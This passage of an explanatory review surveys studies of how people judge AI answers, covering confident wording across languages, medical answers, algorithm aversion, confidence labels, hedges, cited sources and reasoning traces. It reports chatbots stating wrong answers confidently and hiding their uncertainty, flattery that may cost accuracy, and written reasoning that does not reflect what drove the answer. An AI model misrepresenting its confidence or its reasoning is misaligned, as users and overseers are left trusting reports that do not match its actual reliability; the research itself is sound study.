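Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its confidence, by keeping only the readers' estimates from cases where it did. For all three models, these estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But nobody in the experiment spent a session with a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who did might learn to give "not sure" more weight, or might get tired of it.

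The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Someone who learns that option B is doubtful still doesn't know which of A, C and D is right. But the experiment forced people to choose an option, whereas most users can look up the answer or leave the question alone, so knowing when to doubt an answer is probably more useful to them than this result suggests.

### Confident wording across languages

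English speakers know roughly how much confidence "I'm certain it's" and "I think it's" convey, but the conventions vary by language. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, while German and Mandarin speakers use more emphatic phrases. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested both the models and the readers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*.

The researchers gave GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt in each answer. Native-level speakers rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong, and classifiers trained on those ratings labelled Llama's. The models broadly followed each language's norms for expressing certainty. GPT-4o used strong phrases in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones,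 and hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers.

To test how readers respond, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced too few hedges in it. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. Participants never saw the answer itself, so their choices show the effect of the phrase alone.

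| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who relied on strongly worded openings | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |

Multiplying the first row by one of the others gives what Rathi and colleagues call overreliance risk, the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. For GPT-4o, this risk is about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because it combines people's behaviour on geography trivia with the models' errors on exam questions.

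GPT-4o hedges often in Japanese, but that doesn't necessarily make Japanese readers safer, because the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English. This is reasonable in a language where people hedge out of habit or politeness, so developers can't assume that a hedge translated from English will have the same effect.

Whether a confident phrase is evidence that an answer is right depends on the model. In English, GPT-4o was right on about 81% of the questions overall and about 89% of those it answered with strong wording, so its confidence was weak but real evidence. The Llama models were about equally accurate whatever phrase they used, so their wording was useless as evidence. Ulmer and colleagues examined five commercial models and found that results ranged from wording that tracked accuracy perfectly to more confident wording that went with lower accuracy.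 All these models are old, and newer ones may do better, but users would still need to know a particular model's record to judge its confident phrases.

Chatbots seldom express doubt unless prompted. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It answered wrongly 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. In earlier English-language experiments that Rathi and colleagues describe, people relied on a plain "The answer is..." even more than on emphatic phrases. A confident tone can also make readers miss errors in a model's written reasoning.

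### Clear answers to medical questions

Medical questions are a higher-stakes test of belief than geography trivia. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) used questions that patients had asked doctors on the telemedicine site HealthTap. GPT-3 answered 150 of these questions, and four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. By their combined ratings, 56% of the answers were of high accuracy and 44% of low accuracy.

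Lay readers then rated a random mix of doctors' answers and both kinds of AI answer without knowing who had written them.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Ease of understanding, out of 5 | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |
| Readiness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

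A separate group tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

The comparison with doctors is the less informative one, though it has attracted the most attention. The doctors' answers were terse forum posts, some with spelling mistakes. Other physicians who rated both sets of answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy, so the doctors' posts did not set a high standard.

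The difference between the first two columns matters more. Readers favoured the accurate AI answers only slightly. If low-accuracy answers count as wrong, a reader who accepted everything GPT-3 wrote would have a false trust of 44%. A reader who accepted only the answers that seemed valid, at the rates in the table, would have a false trust of 42%.

The label "low accuracy" is somewhat harsh, however. An answer rated "maybe" three times and "yes" once received it, so the group included answers that no physician had called wrong. The participants were also only imagining themselves as patients and faced no consequences for choosing badly. Shekar and colleagues expect the same problem with later models because they can also produce convincing errors. That may be right, but the share of errors has probably changed a great deal since GPT-3.

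One pair of answers shows how hard the readers' task was. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described the drainage tube that treats it. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. Its answer was clear, grammatical and modestly hedged, but it contradicted the doctor's. Clarity is almost no evidence of accuracy, because GPT-3 wrote its bad answers almost as clearly as its good ones.

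### A human-like manner

Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to perceive language models as human, and Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on systems with a more human-like manner. This is consistent with drivers responding better to a voice chatbot that made filler noises.

But making AI more humanlike doesn't always help. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed two decades of consumer experiments and found that people responded worst to AI with a body, such as robots, and better to AI assistants or plain algorithms. Preferences also depend on the situation. In work by Adam and colleagues that Irlenbusch reviews, customers preferred a human at the start of a sale, when social contact matters, and an automated agent when they only had to give their contact details.

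However it affects trust, a human-like manner doesn't help people judge whether an answer is right. A developer chooses a chatbot's voice and small talk once, and they stay the same whether an answer is right or wrong. Flattery and warmth may even mislead people, if training a model to please them also makes it less accurate.

### What the user already knows

Unlike all these cues, knowledge of the subject helps people judge the content of an answer, so it should be the best protection against wrong answers, and sometimes it is. Irlenbusch reports that in a study by Wang and colleagues, people improved on an algorithm's loan evaluations by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice.

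Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether feeling knowledgeable mattered. They asked participants how well they would do on each topic, then compared those who expected to get more than half of the questions right with those who expected to get fewer. With GPT-3.5's answers, the first group scored 60% on the random-pair measure and the second 58%, a gap too small to count as evidence that the groups differed. The result was the same with PaLM 2's answers.

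The same experiment does offer a hint that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. After reading the model's answer, they chose their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they overruled the model, it had been right only 39% of the time, compared with about half the time overall, so they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. But the answers they chose instead were right only 33% of the time. That is better than the 20% they would have got by guessing among the other three options, but worse than the 39% they would have got by keeping the model's answer.

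A non-expert's sense that something is off is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, enough to justify checking the answer but not replacing it with a guess.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers studied doubt about machines long before chatbots. The best-known finding is about how people react after seeing a machine make a mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) opens with a driver who shrugs off choosing a bad route but may hesitate to use a satnav again after it chooses one.

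In the first of the five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They had to forecast how well real applicants had gone on to do, as a percentile of the class, and could use a statistical model built from the same data. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw how accurate the model was, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

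Relying on the model's forecasts would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. They rated their confidence in it at about 2.5 or 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 to 3.2 among people who hadn't seen its forecasts. Seeing their own mistakes did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves.

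Later studies in the series produced much the same pattern with forecasts of airline traffic and with a choice between the model and another person. In the airline forecasts, people's errors were nearly twice the size of the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that tested this.

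The model earned $1.78 for ten forecasts, so it came within five percentiles less than one time in five. Any participant who had expected a sophisticated model to be nearly perfect was right to think less of it after 15 rounds at that accuracy. The participants' mistake was to hold it to a standard that they did not apply to themselves.

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In six experiments, people estimated numbers from a picture, or forecast how popular songs would be or who would be attracted to whom. They followed the same advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also weakened among professionals who made forecasts regularly, who followed the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate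 as a result.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were most reluctant to use an algorithm after watching it fail, and in most of their studies the alternative was the participant's own judgement. *Algorithm Appreciation* mainly compares advice from an algorithm with advice from a stranger. People can prefer an unfamiliar algorithm's advice to a stranger's, prefer their own judgement to both, and become less willing to use the algorithm once they see it make a mistake.

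Later reviews focus on the nature of the task. In *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), Jackson Lu of MIT and seven colleagues combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants and concluded that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task needs no personal treatment. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales or estimating a painting's age. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films because they want to be treated as individuals, even though AI has proved at least as good as people at both tasks.

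Zehnle and colleagues found a small average aversion to AI among 76,142 participants. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same job, the AI would get the better rating about 44% of the time. The aversion was smaller in more realistic experiments and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. But an average near zero can hide two groups with opposite preferences. *In Praise of Computation* describes a population split about evenly between those who prefer a human and those who prefer an algorithm, across a range of settings. Many people in that study came to favour the algorithm more when they learned something about it, while many others did not change their preference.

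Almost all of this research is about which source people choose, not whether they can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. "Appreciation" is too favorable a word for the result of a study by Chevrier and colleagues, cited by Irlenbusch, in which people were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a human, and earned less as a result.

Seeing an error still gives people useful evidence, if they apply it only to similar tasks. Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case has good reason to doubt the next case it cites, but much less reason to doubt its French. Dietvorst's participants learned the correct answer after every forecast, which chatbot users mostly don't. Users who rarely find out which answers were wrong have few errors to learn from, and this may help explain why so many people keep using chatbots they know make mistakes.

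### Stakes, control and the institution behind the system

People are warier of AI when more depends on it. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite studies in which people preferred not to use algorithms for medical decisions and preferred doctors who didn't consult them. Zehnle and colleagues likewise found more negative responses to AI in transport and public safety than in business. People should want more evidence for an answer when the stakes are higher, even though the stakes don't indicate whether it is correct.

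Stakes also change how people understand words like "possible". In research that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. When a cautious chatbot calls an illness "possible", the word may therefore alarm the user more if the illness is serious than if it is minor.

Some apparent distrust is a wish to stay in charge. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Irlenbusch cites an experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused superior human agents as well as superior AI ones, which suggests that they objected more to handing over the decision than to the machine. Being able to adjust a forecast is no evidence that the forecast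 is right, though control can be valuable for other reasons.

People can also doubt a system because they distrust the organisation that runs it. Job applicants can't inspect a hiring algorithm's training data, so they judge it partly by what they think of the employer. When Dargnies and colleagues explained how a hiring algorithm weighed applicants' characteristics, people did not become more willing to accept it. Irlenbusch suggests that the reasons may include suspicion of the institution's motives, overconfidence and a wish for control. But Pethig and Kroenung found that women were more likely to choose an algorithm to evaluate them when the alternative was a man, because they thought the algorithm was more objective.

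An institution's record is weak but real evidence about whether to trust its AI. If a company has hidden faults before, or profits when users stay online longer, people have a reason other than prejudice against machines to doubt its chatbot. But that doubt, like a general warning, applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

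## Do confidence labels, hedged wording and sources help people judge an answer?

A confidence indicator, unlike doubts about a company, can change from one answer to the next, so it could show users which answers to doubt. This works only if it shows higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, users understand its words or numbers in much the same way, and they check or reject the doubtful answers.

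Calibrated confidence labels don't necessarily help people judge answers. Suppose again that 80 of a chatbot's hundred answers are right. If it marked every answer "80% sure", it would be perfectly calibrated, but its users would be no better off than user B. Now suppose it marks 75 answers "high confidence", of which 70 are right, and 25 "low confidence", of which 10 are right. A user who accepts the first group and rejects the second judges 85 answers correctly, and false trust falls from 20% to about 7%. A user who accepts the first group and successfully looks up the other 25 judges 95 correctly.

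### Does a model's wording track its accuracy?

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) gave models hard factual questions. A small program trained on people's ratings of hedged sentences then converted the wording of each answer into a confidence score. The table uses Steyvers and colleagues' random-pair measure, on which guessing would score 50%.

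| Model | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Asked for a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76% | 81% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 82% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 57% | 56% |

Tao and colleagues found that readers couldn't judge from GPT-5's ordinary wording whether an answer was right. Its numerical confidence ratings were a much better guide, so the model had useful information about its own accuracy that it didn't put into words. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges were informative, but its numerical ratings were useless. Developers therefore have to test each model before choosing between words and numbers. GPT-5's wording became a better guide when the model reasoned before answering.

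A model's wording often doesn't match its own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, asked 16 models the same questions repeatedly and treated the consistency of the answers as the model's confidence. Without special instructions, models often sounded almost completely certain even when their answers kept changing. On a scale where 1 means wording matches confidence perfectly and random wording would score about 0.5, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The best simple instructions raised this to between 0.50 and 0.62, and longer prompts that asked the model to reflect on its confidence helped more.

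A model can give the same wrong answer twenty times, so wording that matches its confidence can still misrepresent how likely the answer is to be right. Liu and colleagues found that how well wording matched a model's confidence was mostly only weakly related to how well it matched the truth. Some established methods for aligning confidence with accuracy made the wording less faithful to the model's own uncertainty.

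Models may also express uncertainty less often when users most need it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. It also cites a 2023 study in which models reported 94% confidence on average, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

Developers have since replaced most of these models, and the new ones may do better. But in May 2026, *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) still called the calibration of wording "largely unsolved". In November, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also described models' hedges as frequently miscalibrated, though it cited a 2024 study for this.

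### Do readers understand it the same way?

Even a model that knew exactly how accurate it was would need words that people understand the same way. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began with "I am certain it's". Responses to the phrases in between were more divided, with people relying on the answer 80% of the time after "I'm pretty certain it's" but only 52% of the time after "I'm pretty sure it's". If half of readers act on a phrase and half don't, a model can't use it to convey one level of confidence to everyone.

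Tao and colleagues ran into this problem when they collected ratings of hedged sentences. Crowd workers gave 50,000 ratings, and the researchers kept only those within one standard deviation of the average that careful workers gave for each level of confidence. This rule removed about three quarters of the ratings, but it would have removed only about a third if all the workers had varied as little as the careful ones. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as a score of 100 for a refusal to answer, so the three-quarters figure exaggerates how much attentive readers disagree.

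Yeh and colleagues respond by treating a hedge as a range of probabilities instead of a single number. They record the average probability that readers attach to a phrase and how closely the readers agree. Their program estimates how confident an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using the model's past accuracy, and has another model rewrite the answer with phrases that match the corrected estimate. This improved calibration by up to 58%. But the researchers used language models instead of human readers to build the list of phrases, so the method still needs a test with people.

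Numbers look more exact, but people disagree about what they measure. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American chatbot users, then surveyed 1,000 people and ran an experiment with 5,151. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a medical conversation with confidence labels or percentages.

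Some interviewees took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. The same "85%" could therefore lead one person to check an answer and another to stop checking. There were only eight interviewees, all under 30, which is too few to establish how common these readings are.

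### Do people act on hedges?

Before chatbots became common, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people use a model's confidence scores. People trusted the model's recommendations more when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%, according to the summary in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026).

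Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in ordinary language in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong.

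| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

Half of the AI's answers were right, so accepting fewer of them at random would not have changed people's accuracy. The group with first-person hedges must have rejected mainly wrong answers. Judging from the figures, it accepted about half of the wrong answers and the group without hedges accepted about two thirds, while both accepted nearly all of the right ones. This calculation is rough because the percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

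Random hedges could help because participants were free to open links and search the web. Someone who couldn't check would gain nothing from them. Participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of questions after a first-person hedge, compared with 23% after an answer without one. The hedge seems to have prompted them to check, which can help even when hedges are placed at random, if the truth is easy to find. But the same people did almost as well on unhedged answers as on hedged ones, so occasional doubt may have made them more careful in general.

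The advantage of first-person wording is less certain than the study's title suggests. Only first-person hedges significantly improved accuracy over no hedges, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly. On individual answers, impersonal hedges reduced agreement more (from 85% to 71%) than first-person hedges did (from 80% to 73%).

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which gives developers a commercial reason to avoid them. People with no AI did about as well as the group that saw first-person hedges, and took less time. This is largely because the system was wrong half the time, but it shows that hedges can only limit the damage from a bad system.

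### Labels that match the answer and labels that don't

Fregosi and colleagues compared accurate confidence labels with misleading ones. In their experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice labelled high, medium or low confidence. The "AI" was a script that gave the right solution to ten puzzles. The label was accurate for eight puzzles (high confidence on right advice or low confidence on wrong advice), misleading for seven (the reverse) and medium for five.

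Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence label matched whether it was right, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. With reversed labels, people gave up right answers for wrong advice labelled as confident, and kept wrong answers when right advice was labelled as low-confidence. An odds-based index of giving up right answers rose from 0.14 to 0.46 when labels were reversed, and a similar index of keeping wrong answers rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

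Over the whole session, the high and low labels fitted the advice on 8 of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance, but people followed them anyway. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants partly sensed the mismatches, because they rated advice with fitting labels as more useful. The difference was only 0.12 on a four-point scale, which is weak evidence.

The 20-point gain is probably near the upper limit of what labels could achieve. When the labels were accurate, every high-confidence answer was right and every low-confidence answer was wrong, which no chatbot can match. The accurate and misleading labels were also used on different puzzles, so some of the gain may come from the puzzles. Because everyone saw a label, the experiment cannot show whether good labels are better than none.

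Deliberately misleading labels might also help. A 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, cited by Fregosi and colleagues, found that people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If people discount the probabilities they are shown, exaggerating them may lead people to give the advice the right weight. But the developer would have to guess how much each user discounts them, and anyone who took the numbers literally would trust wrong answers too much.

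Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance in a 2025 experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson, but it also led people to reject more right answers. Warren and colleagues describe this experiment, and one of their interviewees suggested marking the doubtful parts of an answer, which might seem safer than using one label for the whole.

### What people want, and how they respond

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 59% thought so for everyday questions. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked, and 39 said they never did. About 95% were at least somewhat confident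 that they could judge an answer's accuracy.

The experiment suggests that this confidence was misplaced. Its 5,151 participants were also US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was right for some participants and wrong for others. The wrong plant advice was to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight, and the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

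Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a right answer would get a higher rating than a wrong one about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The screenshots came in six designs. One had no indicator, and one had only source icons. The other four showed high or low confidence as a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence alongside source icons, such as a remark that plant experts agreed. People who saw one of these four rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and that of low-confidence answers 3.62. Their average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the confidence shown affected their judgement about as much as whether the answer was right.

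Both effects are small. Low-confidence answers as a group still scored above the middle of the scale, even though "30%", taken literally, means the answer is probably wrong. Warren and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect of confidence depended on the design. The effect also didn't differ significantly by topic when people judged accuracy, although they suggest that indicators worked less well for medical answers.

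Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust and plain labels the highest. That doesn't make plain labels better, because each design appeared with both right and wrong answers, and higher average trust would not by itself help people tell which answers were right.

Once participants learned whether the chatbot had been right, the designs no longer made a significant difference to trust, but correctness had a very large effect. In the four groups that saw a confidence level, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence.

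Warren and colleagues conclude that people lose more trust in a chatbot when it makes errors confidently, and they suggest that developers should err on the side of caution. But high confidence had raised trust to begin with, so the larger drop does not show that people ended up trusting a confident chatbot less than a hesitant one that made the same mistake. Caution can also lead people to reject correct advice, as Fregosi and colleagues' participants often did when it had a low-confidence label. That risk may be acceptable for a drug dose, where accepting a wrong answer can do far more harm than looking up a right one.

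The experiment can't show what accurate indicators would do in real use. The researchers assigned high and low confidence independently of whether the answer was right, so ignoring the indicator was sensible. Participants saw one static image, couldn't open a source and had no decision to make. Someone who used a chatbot for months could learn whether its low-confidence answers were wrong more often, and might then take the label more seriously.

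### Explanations and sources

Interviewees often wanted sources as well as a confidence score, because they could inspect the sources themselves. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether sources help. They gave 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

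| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Final answers that were right | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| False trust | 54% | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but the improvement was modest, and people still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Participants who saw the answer alone accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the study deliberately used questions that most people get wrong.

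Sources alone gave the best results here partly because Theta was so unreliable. If it had been right 80% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as they did here, they would have ended up with the right answer 65% of the time with sources alone and 69% with sources and an explanation. Accepting every answer would have given them 80%. So when a system is fairly reliable, even helpful sources may leave people worse off than if they had accepted everything, because they may keep rejecting right answers.

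Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that people could spot without outside knowledge. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so finding one was a good reason to reject the answer. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of the other wrong answers. Some of that gap could come from the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

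### How a citation reassures without being opened

Sources help most when people read them, but 189 of the 308 participants in the 2025 experiment never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source ended up with the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. People who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

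Sources made people more confident whether or not Theta was right. When it was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. People opened a source in only 28% of these cases. Sources probably raised confidence even when unopened, because otherwise the people who opened one would have needed an implausible average of about 6.7 to account for the increase. The share of people who wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question also fell, from 65% to 47%.

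Participants' comments suggest how this happens. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees thought a link made it seem as though the chatbot had done research. In the 2024 experiment on hedges, a participant reported assuming an answer was right if a link's title agreed with it. People in that experiment said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on their own reading of the sources, but they opened a link for only about a third. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources.

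In the 2025 experiment, the researchers attached sources equally to right and wrong answers, so the presence of links was no evidence that an answer was right. People who didn't open the sources felt surer of their final answers but didn't accept more wrong ones. They accepted 76% of the wrong answers, slightly fewer than the 81% that people accepted when there were no sources.

Ordinary chatbots may do worse, because their sources are often less reliable than Theta's. In the broadcasters' test, 31% of news answers had serious sourcing problems. Kim and colleagues warn that bad or broken links could make an answer look more trustworthy without giving readers a way to correct it. Several people Warren and colleagues interviewed had already followed links to pages that did not exist.

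The interviewees wanted the chatbot to show the passage that supports each claim, so they could check it without leaving the conversation. This would probably lead more people to look at the evidence. But the software would have to copy the passage directly from the source page, because a quotation the model made up could reassure people even more than a bare link.

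## Does showing the model's reasoning help people spot wrong answers?

By writing out the reasoning behind its answer, a chatbot can give users something to check without sending them to another page. A wrong answer usually comes from a mistake, such as an arithmetic error or an invented fact, that a reader may find in the steps. But this helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if the reasoning behind wrong answers looks worse and readers make the effort to notice.

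### Explanations and agreement

Early experiments seemed to show that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was more accurate than the people it advised in every experiment they reviewed, so an explanation that only persuaded people to agree with the AI would also have improved their results. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

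Bansal and colleagues ran a study with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as its users. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Most saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and some of them also saw an explanation: highlighted text in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

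The AI's recommendation and confidence score helped people even without an explanation. On beer reviews, people who saw them were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people working without it. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues later found much the same when a chatbot explained its answers to factual questions.

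The logic questions show why this can happen. One of the researchers wrote an argument for every option in the same tone and at the same length, so the arguments for wrong recommendations were as polished as those for right ones. Readers also seldom used explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Among participants who saw explanations and whose comments the researchers analysed, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them this way.

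Book reviews were an exception, where explaining the recommendation improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and so learned to be wary of it.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain these results differently in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. Checking an argument about a logic question takes about as much work as answering the question, so many people don't bother. An explanation should reduce overreliance when checking it is much easier than doing the task.

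Researchers tested this with 731 people and a set of mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. For some participants, the AI also drew its route on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route did not clearly change how often people accepted wrong exits. In large mazes, which are tedious to solve by hand, people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route. A written route ("left, up, right") was harder to follow and worked no better than no explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

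These results show that explanations can help, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. Every wrong suggestion came with a line that crossed a wall, which anyone can see. A layperson may not see any mistake in a fluent but wrong paragraph about a tax rule. The blue line is even further from ordinary use, because software that can mark exactly where an answer goes wrong has already detected the error and could withdraw the answer.

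### What a reasoning trace shows

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. Writing one tends to make the answer more accurate, but the trace may not show how the model reached that answer. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which models' written reasoning did not reflect the factors that had determined their answers. Readers may still take a trace for an accurate record because it often reads like someone thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and corrections. Users of the leading chatbots may not even see the raw trace, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead.

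Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions by picking the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

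One of the problems was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. In its trace, the model restated the problem, said it would go step by step, and later noted that each sprint was 60 metres. Deleting the restatement changed nothing, presumably because the model could still see the original question, but deleting the remark about going step by step led the model to write something else. A reader would naturally assume that the later sentence depended on the restatement.

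This is good evidence that people misread how a trace develops, but it doesn't show that the trace didn't affect the answer. Removing a filler phrase may only change the order in which the model mentions things. Both models solved all the problems, and Levy and colleagues measured changes in the next sentence, not in the final answer.

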